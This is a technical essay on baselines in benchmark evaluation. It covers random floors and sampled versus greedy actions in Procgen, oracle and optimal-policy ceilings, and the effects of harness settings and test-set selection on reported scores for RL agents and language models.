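Agents in five of the eight games clearly score above chance on held-out levels. They probably do in BigFish and BossFight too, since all six runs beat the floor in both games, but the test was inconclusive because the two network designs gave very different results. In BigFish, the standard network averaged 1.22 and the variant 4.42, so the pooled scores vary widely around their mean. Heist is the only game where the agents' average is below the floor, and the difference is small enough to be chance.

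### Heist after longer training

The Heist agents that trained for 25 million steps make the best case for measuring a floor:

| | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |
| Random floor | 3.54 | 3.15 | 0.39 |
| Difference | 3.40 | −0.15 | 3.55 |

On training levels of Heist, the agents reach the gem in about 69% of episodes, roughly twice as often as the random policy. On held-out levels, they reach it in 30% of episodes and the random policy does so in 32%, so the agents lose their entire advantage over random play. Without the random policy's score as a floor, a reader would see only that the agents lose more than half of their return on new levels, and might reasonably suppose that they had learned to play Heist moderately well.

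On new levels, the agents could be up to about 4 percentage points better than a random policy or 7 points worse, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.73 to 0.44. Even a 4-point improvement would be small for 25 million steps of training.

Comparing these agents with the ones trained for 8 million steps supports the same conclusion. The training return rose from 4.42 at 8 million steps to 6.94 at 25 million, while the held-out return rose only from 2.88 to 3.00. The longer runs also played 256 copies of the game in parallel instead of 16, so the amount of training was not the only difference.

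The gap of 0.39 between the floors could mean that the training levels happened to be slightly easier, which could also inflate the agents' gap. But each floor has a standard error of 0.24, so their difference has a standard error of about 0.34, and 0.39 may be noise. Running more random episodes would take very little compute and would make the estimate more precise. Subtracting the floors, as in the last row of the table, is still only a rough correction, because levels that are easy for a random player are not necessarily easy for a trained agent.

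### Whether every gap needs a floor

Keshari recommends that researchers report the random floor on both sets of levels whenever they report a gap. This takes a few minutes of computing, and Heist is an example of where it can matter. A floor can also expose problems in how researchers test an agent. When Keshari made the same agents always take their most probable action, their held-out returns in Miner and Heist fell clearly below random play.

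The evidence that *every* gap needs a floor is weaker, partly because the agents in the study play poorly. At 8 million steps, their normalized held-out return averages 0.19 over the eight games. Keshari points out that the training code also left out the reward normalization used in standard implementations, which probably held the agents back. The floor adds less information as agents play better. The StarPilot agents averaged 27.87 on held-out levels after 25 million steps, and knowing that random play averages 1.67 doesn't change how to read that result. The floor matters most for short training runs and for games that standard methods handle badly. Heist seems to be one of those games in general. Keshari read its held-out curve off a figure by Cobbe and colleagues, whose agents had the full easy-mode training, and it ends near 2.

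Beating random play also proves little. The Dodgeball agents did so in all six runs, averaging 1.09 against 0.47, but the blind policy of Cobbe and colleagues scored 1.5 in the same game. The published constants all appear to be rounded to the nearest half point, but even a true value of 1.25 would be higher than the agents' average. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different code and different levels. Still, the agents could see the screen and scored no higher than a policy that couldn't.

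CoinRun shows how this can mislead someone interested in the gap. The three runs with the variant network averaged 4.97 on training levels and 5.10 on held-out levels, almost exactly what the blind policy scored. Without that comparison, the results would look like modest but genuine generalization, because the returns are far above the random floors of 2.94 and 3.28 and the gap is practically zero. A blind policy receives no observations, so it cannot distinguish training levels from held-out ones, and its expected gap is zero unless one set of levels is easier. An agent that had learned to run right and jump without using its observations would therefore also beat the random floor with no gap. It is unknown whether these agents did that, but neither the gap nor the random floor can rule it out.

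Keshari acknowledges that the best constant action or an observation-free baseline would be a stricter reference, and did not measure either. On Procgen, researchers can run a rough version of the stricter test without training another agent, by comparing held-out returns with the 2020 constants. This check would also have flagged Heist, where the held-out return of 3.00 is below the R_min of 3.5. On a new benchmark, or in a new mode of an old one, an observation-free baseline takes as much compute as training another agent. It seems worthwhile for the people who release a benchmark to measure this baseline at least once. The random floor takes so little compute that researchers can measure it on their own levels for every paper, and it remains better for finding faults in an evaluation script.

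### Agents that do nothing

Language-agent benchmarks have the same problem, and their most revealing low baseline is often an agent that does nothing. τ-bench tests whether a language model can handle customer-service requests, including changes to airline bookings. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules do not allow to be changed, and the agent should refuse them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed because the grading counted them as successes on impossible requests.

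A random baseline would probably have missed this fault, because an agent that called the booking tools at random would have changed things it should have left alone. Doing nothing is a constant action, and it scored very well on these tasks. The GPT-4o agent may still have passed tasks that require real work and failed some of the impossible ones, so the result does not show that it was useless. Separate pass rates for possible and impossible requests would show whether it did. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, the code repository that accompanies the paper, lists a patch that stops the do-nothing agent from scoring so high.

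Designers can also build this reference into the score. *GoldiBench* (2026) tests agents on editing tasks in professional software and measures how far the edited file is from a target:

closeness = 1 − (distance from result to target) / (distance from starting file to target)

A perfect edit scores 1, and an untouched file scores 0. An agent that moves the file further from the target gets a negative score. The calculation is the same as Procgen's normalized return, except that the low reference is the result of doing nothing on each task.

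## Sampled or greedy actions, and other choices at test time

A PPO agent's network outputs a probability for each of Procgen's 15 actions, and the code that tests the agent has to turn those probabilities into a single button press. It can draw an action at random according to the probabilities, which gives sampled actions, or it can always take the most probable one, which gives greedy actions:

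sampled: a ~ π(· | o)

greedy: a = argmax<sub>a</sub> π(a | o)

Here *o* is the observation and π(*a* | *o*) is the probability of action *a*. If the network gives "left" a probability of 0.40 and "right" 0.35 on some screen, the sampled agent goes right on about a third of its visits to that screen, while the greedy agent never does. The two agents have the same weights but follow different policies, so they can earn different returns on the same levels.

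The sampled and greedy policies are nearly the same when one action has almost all the probability. If the top action has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the sampled agent takes a different action about once in 100 steps, which rarely matters. If the probability is 0.40, it takes a different action in 60% of steps.

PPO collects its experience by sampling actions, so it trains the sampled policy. Greedy selection tests a policy derived from it that was not used during training. Value-based methods such as Q-learning, by contrast, estimate the future return of each action and train the agent to take the action with the highest estimate.

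### One set of weights, two scores

Keshari tested both rules on the 48 checkpoints from the random-floor study at 8 million steps, using the same levels. The table shows the held-out returns and the generalization gap under each rule.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled return | Greedy return | Sampled gap | Greedy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
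| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

The most extreme result is in Miner, where agents score five times the random floor with sampled actions and about half of it with greedy actions. Switching from sampled to greedy actions moves all six runs from above the floor to below it. In Heist, agents reach the gem in about 29% of held-out levels with sampled actions and about 5% with greedy actions, compared with 32% for random play.

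Averaged over the eight games on Procgen's normalized scale, the same weights score 0.19 with sampled actions and 0.05 with greedy ones. But greedy actions do better in FruitBot (in all six runs) and BossFight (in five of six), and the differences in StarPilot, BigFish and Dodgeball are small enough to be noise. Because the effect varies by game, no correction factor could convert greedy scores into sampled ones.

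Poor generalization cannot be the whole reason for the greedy failures, because they also occur on the training levels. On Miner's training levels, the greedy agents average 1.21, about the same as random play, while the sampled agents average 7.48. The Heist agents trained for 25 million steps reach the gem in 69% of training levels when they sample actions, but only in 36% when they act greedily, the same as random play.

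The gap between training and held-out scores changes too. In Heist, it is 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with greedy ones. The weaker policy again has the smaller gap. With greedy actions, the agent averages 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on held-out levels, while random play scores above 3 on both.

Choosing sampled or greedy actions can change which method looks better. In Miner, Keshari's multi-scale network scores 6.26 against the standard network's 5.60 with sampled actions, but 0.50 against 0.70 with greedy actions. Neither difference is reliable with three runs per network, but published comparisons often rest on differences this small and on as few runs.

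### Entropy as a sign of failed training

Before testing an agent, researchers often look at its policy entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions:

H = −Σ<sub>a</sub> π(a | o) ln π(a | o)

The entropy is 0 when one action has all the probability and ln 15 ≈ 2.71 when all 15 actions are equally likely. It usually falls as an agent learns which actions are good, so entropy that stays high can look like a sign of failed training.

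This reading fails on Procgen because several buttons do the same thing. Suppose a Miner agent puts all its probability on moving left, split evenly among the three buttons that do so. Its entropy is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, although its behaviour is completely predictable. PPO implementations usually add a small bonus for high entropy to encourage exploration, as Keshari's did, and spreading probability over equivalent buttons increases that bonus without lowering the return.

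To find out which actions were equivalent, Keshari saved 400 states per game from random play and tried every action from each, followed by four steps of doing nothing. Actions counted as equivalent if they led to the same images, rewards and episode endings. He then added the probabilities of equivalent actions in each state and recalculated the entropy.

| Game | Distinct effects | Raw entropy | Entropy after merging | Share due to equivalent actions |
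|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 11 | 1.79 | 1.12 | 37% |
| FruitBot | 4 | 2.08 | 0.70 | 66% |
| BigFish | 9 | 1.97 | 1.32 | 33% |
| CoinRun | 9 | 2.26 | 0.93 | 59% |
| Miner | 5 | 2.08 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Dodgeball | 10 | 2.43 | 1.66 | 32% |
| BossFight | 10 | 2.33 | 1.37 | 41% |
| Heist | 9 | 2.57 | 1.69 | 34% |

An entropy of H is equivalent to an even choice among e<sup>H</sup> actions. In Miner that is about eight actions before merging those with the same effect and two afterwards, so most of the apparent randomness was between equivalent buttons. Dividing the raw entropy by the maximum for five distinct effects, ln 5 ≈ 1.61, would not solve the problem, because Miner's raw entropy is 129% of that maximum.

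Keshari treated a raw entropy above 2.0 as a warning, which flagged six of the eight games. But in four of those six (FruitBot, CoinRun, Miner and Dodgeball), the sampled policies score clearly above the random floor. The number of false alarms depends partly on the threshold, which Keshari chose himself. A threshold of 2.1 would have flagged only four games, leaving out Miner and FruitBot. Low entropy doesn't prove success either, because a policy can strongly prefer the wrong action.

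The measurement also depends on which states the researcher includes. For StarPilot after 25 million steps, the entropy was 2.15 over the first 1,024 states of the test and 1.58 over a random sample of all the states visited.

Entropy is more useful as a hint that the action rule may matter. Both games in which greedy agents scored clearly below the random floor were among the six that Keshari flagged. But entropy does not predict which rule will do better. Miner and FruitBot have almost the same entropy, both before and after merging, yet greedy actions sharply lower the score in Miner and improve it in FruitBot. Testing the agent under both rules takes little compute and directly shows which one scores higher.

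### Why greedy actions can do worse than random ones

Keshari's preferred explanation is that a greedy agent turns weak and arbitrary preferences into fixed behaviour, which can trap it in a loop. For example, suppose a corridor has two positions, with a wall at the left end and an exit at the right end. The agent starts in the left position, where its policy goes right with probability 0.6. In the right position, the policy mistakenly goes left with probability 0.6. A greedy agent therefore moves back and forth forever, while a sampled agent gets out after 6.7 steps on average, less than one step slower than a random agent, which takes 6.

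This mechanism might also explain why FruitBot is different. The robot in that game moves forward whatever the agent does, so a greedy agent cannot get stuck, while a sampled agent will occasionally steer into a wall by chance. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Another explanation is that several buttons can have the same effect. Suppose a Miner agent gives each of the three buttons for moving left a probability of 0.2 and the only button for moving up 0.25. Sampling would move the agent left with probability 0.6, but greedy selection would choose up because that is the most likely single button.

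Keshari checked this by changing the greedy rule. The new rule adds up the probabilities of equivalent actions, picks the group with the largest total and then takes the most probable button in that group. If split probabilities were the main problem, this merged rule should have repaired much of the damage. It changed the kind of action chosen in 38% of steps in Miner, 61% in CoinRun and 73% in Heist, but returns did not recover:

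| Game | Random floor | Greedy | Merged greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 5.93 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 3.57 | 2.71 | 5.72 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 2.88 |

The merged rule did not significantly beat ordinary greedy selection in any of the eight games and did significantly worse in five. This counts against split probabilities as the main cause and fits the loop explanation, but the check is weak because Keshari merged actions only if they were equivalent in every state he sampled from that game. Actions that are equivalent in only some states remained separate.

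The action groups may also have been wrong for trained agents. In StarPilot, where merging should have made little difference, the average return fell from 17.89 to 14.70. That drop could be chance, but Keshari suspects that some actions have the same effect in the states a random player reaches but different effects in the states a trained agent reaches. Counting how often greedy agents revisit a state would test the loop explanation more directly, as would making them take a random action once every 20 steps and checking whether their returns recover.

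Some methods deliberately vary an agent's behaviour at test time. ExpGen, which Zisselman and colleagues built on their exploring agents, trains several reward-seeking agents and one explorer. When the reward-seeking agents agree on an action in a new level, ExpGen takes it. When they disagree, the explorer takes over and moves to another part of the level, where the reward-seeking agents may agree again. After training on 200 levels, ExpGen solved 74% of held-out levels in Heist and 83% in Maze, where the previous best method had solved 66%. Zisselman and colleagues attribute the improvement to the trained explorer, which covers a level much more effectively than random actions do. Their result supports exploring when the agent is unsure of the right action, but it doesn't show that sampling is the best way to explore.

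### What the released code does

Papers often do not state whether actions were sampled or greedy at test time, so Keshari read the evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects released between 2019 and 2025. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of their PPO-style agents. The twelfth trains on the full distribution of levels and has no held-out test.

In nine of the eleven projects, the test code does not specify whether to sample actions or select them greedily. Three of these call a function that samples by default, and six reuse the training loop, which samples because PPO requires it. The other two make the choice deliberately. UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images during training, explicitly turns off greedy selection, and Impoola has a configuration option for it.

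The six projects that reuse the training loop also report a running average of returns on held-out levels. During training, the agent plays these levels in separate copies of the game using its current weights, and the code reports the mean return of recent episodes. The agent does not learn from these episodes, but its weights keep changing as it trains on other levels, so the average describes several successive policies rather than one checkpoint that another researcher could load and test.

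Suppose the return on training levels rises steadily from 8 to 9 over the last stretch of training, while the held-out return stays at 6. The running averages over that stretch are 8.5 and 6, a gap of 2.5, while the gap at the final checkpoint is 3. But a running average is less affected by an unusually good or bad final checkpoint. Keshari did not measure how much the two kinds of score differ in these projects.

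Researchers who test an agent on many copies of a game in parallel also have to decide which episodes to count. Suppose 100 copies start together, and the agent fails after 50 steps in half of its episodes and succeeds after 200 steps in the other half. If the test stops after the first 100 finished episodes, only about 11 will be successes, because copies that fail early start again and can fail again while the successful episodes are still running. Keshari avoided this bias by counting the same number of episodes from each copy.

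Sampling actions on both training and held-out levels measures the same policy on each, and it is the policy that PPO trained, so the audit does not discredit published Procgen results. Keshari found no project that measured its two returns by different procedures. In Miner, sampling actions on training levels and choosing them greedily on held-out levels would give a gap of 7.48 − 0.60 = 6.88, over four times the gap when both are sampled. The opposite combination would give −4.72.

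Sampling is a sensible default for PPO agents, and greedy selection is appropriate when the agent is meant to be used that way. But papers tend not to mention the rule when nobody deliberately chose it, so readers may compare a sampled score in one paper with a greedy score in another. The audit covers only the released code, so it cannot show how often this has happened.

### The same model at 70.3% and 100%

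Tests of language models have similar hidden settings. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people need. *Results*, from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026, in a run that used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

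The setups differ in the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's testing policy defines two harnesses. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, and a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own tools for managing memory. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and, when the conversation gets too long, condenses it.

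OpenAI had complained about the standard conditions in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each step. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games and cut its output to about a sixth.

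OpenAI's argument resembles the case for sampling PPO's actions, since OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its products. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defends the Standard harness as a way to compare companies on equal terms and argues that a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with labels, which seems right. The adapter score better reflects what a customer can get from the model, but it measures the model together with its company's memory tools.

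The effect of the harness also depends on other settings, such as reasoning effort. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the adapter score stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort levels, while the standard score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The difference between harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort. ARC Prize reports single runs rather than averages, so some of the variation may be chance.

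The choice of setup can change the ranking, as it does in Miner. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness, 81.2% to 70.3%. In ARC Prize's results, GPT-6.2 Astra leads, 100% to 97.72%.

Comparisons over time are just as easy to get wrong when the harness changes. The same results list 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, but the July score used the Standard harness and the September score used the adapter. With the Standard harness for both, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

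## Oracle baselines and upper limits

Keshari's FruitBot agents had a normalized held-out return of 0.72, meaning their score was 72% of the way from R_min, the score of a blind policy, to R_max. R_max should approximate the score of perfect play, but in FruitBot it comes from another PPO agent that trained far longer. The 0.72 therefore measures how close Keshari's agents came to that agent's score, and a perfect player might score higher than both.

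Researchers use the words "oracle", "ceiling" and "upper bound" for at least four different references:

| Reference | What it has that the tested agent lacks | Can the tested agent beat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest achievable score | nothing, since it depends only on the levels and on what an agent can observe | no |
| Agent trained on the test distribution | the test levels, or unlimited levels like them | yes |
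| Optimal policy with privileged information | facts the agent cannot observe, such as the full map | no |
| Agent selected on test levels | test scores for choosing settings or a checkpoint | yes |

Suppose a game gives 10 points for picking the right one of two identical doors and nothing for the wrong one. A program that reads the level's data scores 10, while the best policy that uses only the screen averages 5. A PPO agent might average 4.6 after training on unlimited levels and 3.9 after training on 200. If the researchers pick the second agent's best checkpoint on the test levels, its average might be 4.1. The score of 3.9 is then 39%, 78%, 85% or 95% of "the oracle", depending on whether the paper uses 10, 5, 4.6 or 4.1 as the reference.

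### How Procgen set R_max

Cobbe and colleagues set R_max in three ways. In 11 of the 16 games, they could work out the largest possible reward from the rules. The cheese in Maze is worth 10 points, so R_max is 10. In CaveFlyer, Chaser and Climber, they generated many levels and averaged the largest reward achievable on each, which gave 12, 13 and 12.6 in easy mode. In StarPilot and FruitBot, a theoretical limit is easy to establish, but it isn't obvious how close an agent can get to it, so they used the score of PPO trained with batches eight times the usual size for 8 billion steps, 320 times the recommended number in easy mode. They watched these agents play and judged them very close to optimal.

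A maximum taken from the rules assumes that every level is solvable. If a share *u* of levels is unsolvable and pays nothing, while every other level pays R_max, a perfect player has a normalized return of

1 − u × R_max / (R_max − R_min)

In most games this hardly matters. If 1% of Maze levels were unsolvable, perfect play would still score 0.98 in easy mode. Jumper is an exception because of the fault that ends about 7% of its levels after one action. If the fault is that common in easy mode, where the constants are 3 and 10, perfect play scores only 0.90. An agent with a return of 9 would then have a published score of 0.86, although it had covered 95% of the achievable range. For an agent with a return of 5, the figures are 0.29 and 32%, so the correction matters mainly for strong agents.

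A learned ceiling, by contrast, may be lower than the true optimum. The PPO agents used to set the StarPilot constant presumably met any unsolvable levels too, so their score already accounts for those levels, but better play may be possible. Keshari's StarPilot agents averaged 27.87 after 25 million steps, a normalized return of 0.41 with the published R_max of 64. If perfect play earned 80 and R_max were set to that value, their normalized return would be 0.33. With the published R_max, an agent that played better than the PPO agents could score above 1.

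### Benchmarks with a known optimal policy

When a benchmark's upper limit comes from a trained agent, researchers can't tell whether the best agent so far is nearly perfect or merely better than its rivals. In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing the lowest possible cost first and then solving for rules of motion that make it the lowest. Researchers usually fix the rules first and then look for the best policy, which nobody can compute for most interesting tasks.

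A task whose state is a single number *s* shows how this works. Each step costs 1.5s² + a², where *a* is the action, and a cost one step later counts half as much. The designer wants the lowest total cost from *s* to be V(s) = 2s². The next state is f(s) + a, and *f* is still open. The lowest total cost has to satisfy

V(s) = min<sub>a</sub> [ 1.5s² + a² + ½ V(f(s) + a) ]

The best action is a = −f(s)/2, which turns the right-hand side into 1.5s² + f(s)²/2. This equals 2s² whenever f(s)² = s². So f(s) = s works, with optimal action −s/2, and so does f(s) = −s or any rule that switches between the two. In higher dimensions, the designer can rotate the state by an amount that depends on the state, which makes the motion complicated without changing the optimal cost. Random noise in the motion only adds a constant.

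With the optimum known, Ibrahim and colleagues can measure an agent's distance from it:

optimality gap = (agent's return − optimal return) / |optimal return|

Returns here are negative costs, so the gap is 0 for an optimal agent and −1 for an agent that incurs twice the optimal cost. In the example, when f(s) = s, an agent that always chooses a = 0 incurs a cost of 1.5s² at every step, for a total of 3s² and a gap of −0.5.

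In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) trained five standard algorithms (PPO, A2C, SAC, TD3 and DDPG) on simulated robot arms and vehicles. They also included a quadrotor in gusty wind and a family of tasks in which the optimal action changes abruptly. The table converts their average gaps into multiples of the optimal cost.

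| Task | Best method | Its cost | Runner-up | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, varied starting positions | TD3 | 59.5 × optimum | SAC | 166 × optimum |
| Robot arm, fixed starting position | PPO | 65.6 × optimum | DDPG | 649 × optimum |
| Vehicle with delayed controls | PPO | 16.8 × optimum | A2C | 5,601 × optimum |
| Quadrotor | PPO | 1.59 × optimum | SAC | 1.61 × optimum |
| Abrupt optimal actions | SAC | 2.05 × optimum | DDPG | 2.18 × optimum |

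PPO performs best on both the vehicle and the quadrotor. If the best agent's score had set the upper limit, PPO would have scored 1 on both tasks, and readers could not have known that its cost is 17 times the optimal cost on one and 1.6 times on the other. Ouerdane and colleagues describe PPO on the vehicle as near the optimum, but this is true only compared with the other four methods.

The multiples are imprecise. The 95% interval for PPO on the vehicle is about 6 to 32, and these ratios can become very large when the optimal cost is small. PPO and A2C also got many more training steps on the vehicle than the other algorithms, so the ranking is less informative than the distance from the optimum.

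Both papers also report a discounted regret, which adds up how much less reward the agent's action earns than the optimal one. As printed, the formula compares the two actions in the same state at every step, so it doesn't penalize the agent for having reached a worse state. In the example, always choosing a = 0 would have a regret of −s²/2, which makes it look better than the optimal policy. The optimality gap does not have this fault, and neither does the regret in curriculum methods, which compares whole returns.

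A known optimum is also reliable only where its proof holds. For the tasks with abrupt optimal actions, the construction is valid only if a certain inequality is satisfied, and one of the five configurations violates it (1.43, where at least 1.9 is required). Ouerdane and colleagues say they exclude this configuration, but the caption of their results table includes it.

Because each generated task has its own known optimum, results from many tasks can be compared on one scale. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an experiment that used PPO on 160 unstable systems, with the Adam optimizer on half and a variant called RAdam on the other half. The variance of the cost relative to the optimum differed between the halves by a factor of 2.59, far more than chance would explain. Raw returns could not have supported this comparison, because the optimal cost varies between systems.

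These tasks have simple cost formulas and take a few numbers as input instead of images. The comparisons in the table measure how well agents learn a task, not how well they handle new levels. The tasks complement Procgen but could not replace it.

### Oracles that see more than the agent

An optimal policy can still be an unfair reference if it has information that the agent lacks. Ouerdane and colleagues split the difference into two parts, which in terms of returns are

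oracle − agent = (oracle − best possible with the agent's information) + (best possible with the agent's information − agent)

They call the first bracket the information penalty and the second the learning gap. In the game with two doors, the agent that averages 3.9 is 6.1 points below the program that reads the level's data. The information penalty accounts for 5 of these points, which no amount of training would recover. The other 1.1 come from the agent's failure to learn. For a standard linear system with noisy sensors, Ouerdane and colleagues derive the penalty exactly and show that it grows with the remaining uncertainty about the true state.

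The same issue arises in Procgen's CaveFlyer and Jumper, where the screen shows only part of the level. A player who has to search for the goal may be unable to achieve a maximum computed from the whole map. This problem does not affect the best possible return that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found with a solver for their mazes, because their agents could see the whole maze.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

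Another way to get a high reference is to train on the test set itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, did this with language models to find out whether common benchmarks still measure generalization. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the oracle, on its test questions, and then scored both on the test questions:

Oracle Performance Gap = (oracle's accuracy − trained model's accuracy) / oracle's accuracy

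The models were the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The datasets were GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH and DeepScaler (competition mathematics), and HeadQA (Spanish medical exams). The reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO, a variant of PPO that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The last column of the table was recalculated by dividing the same difference by the oracle's improvement over the untrained model.

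| Dataset | Model | Untrained | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Oracle Performance Gap | Share of oracle's gain missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% | 0% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% | −1% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% | 19% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% | 4% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% | −17% |
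| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% | 4% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% | 3% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% | 2% |

With reinforcement learning, the gap was close to zero everywhere, and it stayed at or below 1.1% with another reinforcement learning algorithm, with Llama-3-8B and on three further question sets. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, it was 16% to 36% on three of the datasets and just under 5% on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues conclude that these test sets no longer measure generalization well for reinforcement learning, because a model gains almost nothing from having seen them.

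The formula understates the gap when the untrained model is already good. On GSM8K, the 3B model falls 0.94 points short of its oracle, which is 1% of the oracle's accuracy but 19% of the 4.96 points the oracle gained from training. Even the untrained model would have a gap of only 5.6% on this test, so the range from no learning to oracle performance is very narrow. The model trained on a tenth of the GSM8K training set scored 82.95, slightly below the untrained model, yet its gap is only 5.7%.

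The uncertainty is large on this scale as well. The 95% intervals are ±0.49 for the trained model and ±0.35 for the oracle, so the difference could be about 0.3 to 1.5 points, or 7% to 31% of the oracle's gain. These intervals reflect only the variation across ten evaluations of the same models, and retraining them would add more. However, the missing share is also small in most of the other rows. On HeadQA, both models got about 97% or more of the oracle's gain without seeing the test questions. The main finding still holds after the recalculation, but the evidence for it is much stronger on HeadQA than on GSM8K.

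#### Whether the oracle is an upper limit

Chen and colleagues treat the oracle as an upper bound on what a model can achieve by memorizing the test. But the 3B oracle still got 35% of the MATH test questions wrong after several passes of training on them, while a model that had memorized every answer would score 100%. GRPO never gives the model the correct answer. It only reinforces correct answers that the model produces, so the model learns nothing from a question when all its sampled answers are wrong.

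Procgen has an even clearer example of an oracle that is not an upper limit. Cobbe and colleagues picked one hard level in each of eight games and trained PPO on that level alone for 200 million steps. The average return was 0 in all eight games, because an untrained agent almost never reaches a reward by chance. An agent trained on many other levels, including easy ones, might well do better without ever having seen the hard level.

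The supervised oracles are weaker still. In seven of the eight rows, they score no higher than the untrained model. For example, the 3B oracle gets 40% on MATH, while the untrained model gets 62%. On HeadQA, the oracle and untrained scores are identical to the second decimal for both models, which may be a mistake in the table. A large gap to such an oracle mostly shows that this kind of fine-tuning damaged the model, but less so on the questions it had trained on.

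A gap near zero has at least two explanations. Training may have taught skills that carry over fully to new questions, or it may have mostly taught things that don't depend on the questions, such as how to format an answer. The second seems plausible for HeadQA, where the 7B model scores lower than the 3B model before training and then gains 23 points. Under either explanation, the benchmark could still be used to distinguish better methods from worse ones. The best DeepScaler score in the table is below 43%, which leaves plenty of room for a better method to score higher.

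#### Equal averages, different difficulties

Chen and colleagues argue that averages hide the gap between a model trained on the test problems and models trained on other problems. They sorted MATH problems into five difficulty levels, trained a separate model on each level, and tested every model on all five training sets. The 7B models had nearly equal averages, from 78.6% to 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the model trained on them scored 64%, while the other four averaged 55%. On the easiest problems, the corresponding scores were 97% and 94%.

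This is good evidence that an average can conceal differences, but it doesn't show whether the model scored 64% because it had practised on hard problems in general or because it had practised on those exact problems. A test on new problems should have helped. On that test, the 7B model trained on the hardest level beat the untrained one by only 2.5 points, compared with 12 on its training problems. For the 3B model, the advantage was 25 points on new problems and 3 on training problems. The scores are consistent with only 40 test problems per level, in which case one problem is worth 2.5 points and neither result is reliable. Chen and colleagues also chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on this same test set.

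### Choosing settings and checkpoints on test data

Picking a checkpoint by its test score inflates the reported score, even when all the checkpoints are equally good. If the test scores of 20 equally good checkpoints vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. The best-value averages that Cherepanov and colleagues report have the same kind of bias.

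The standard treatment of this problem comes from image classification. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine methods that train on several kinds of image, such as photos and cartoons, and then have to classify another kind, such as sketches. They chose each method's settings in three ways:

- by accuracy on held-back images of the training kinds
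- by leaving out one training kind at a time and testing on it
- by accuracy on images of the test kind, which they call oracle selection

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" rejects oracle selection as a valid way to benchmark, and limits it to 20 evaluations on test data per method, one for each combination of hyperparameters, at the end of training. It uses separate images for selection and scoring, so choosing the highest of several noisy results does not inflate the reported score. The score still benefits from choosing hyperparameters with data from the test distribution.

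That advantage was about 2 points on average, but some methods gained more than others. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which simply minimizes average error, scored 67.0 with ordinary validation and 68.9 with the oracle. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features that predict the label equally well in every kind of image, rose from 66.0 to 69.2, overtaking ERM. Nearly all of IRM's extra gain came from Colored MNIST, a set of tinted digits in which the relation between image and label changes between groups. IRM rose from 51.8 to 70.2 on that dataset, while ERM rose from 52.0 to 58.5. On the other six datasets, ERM still led by an average of 1.8 points under oracle selection.

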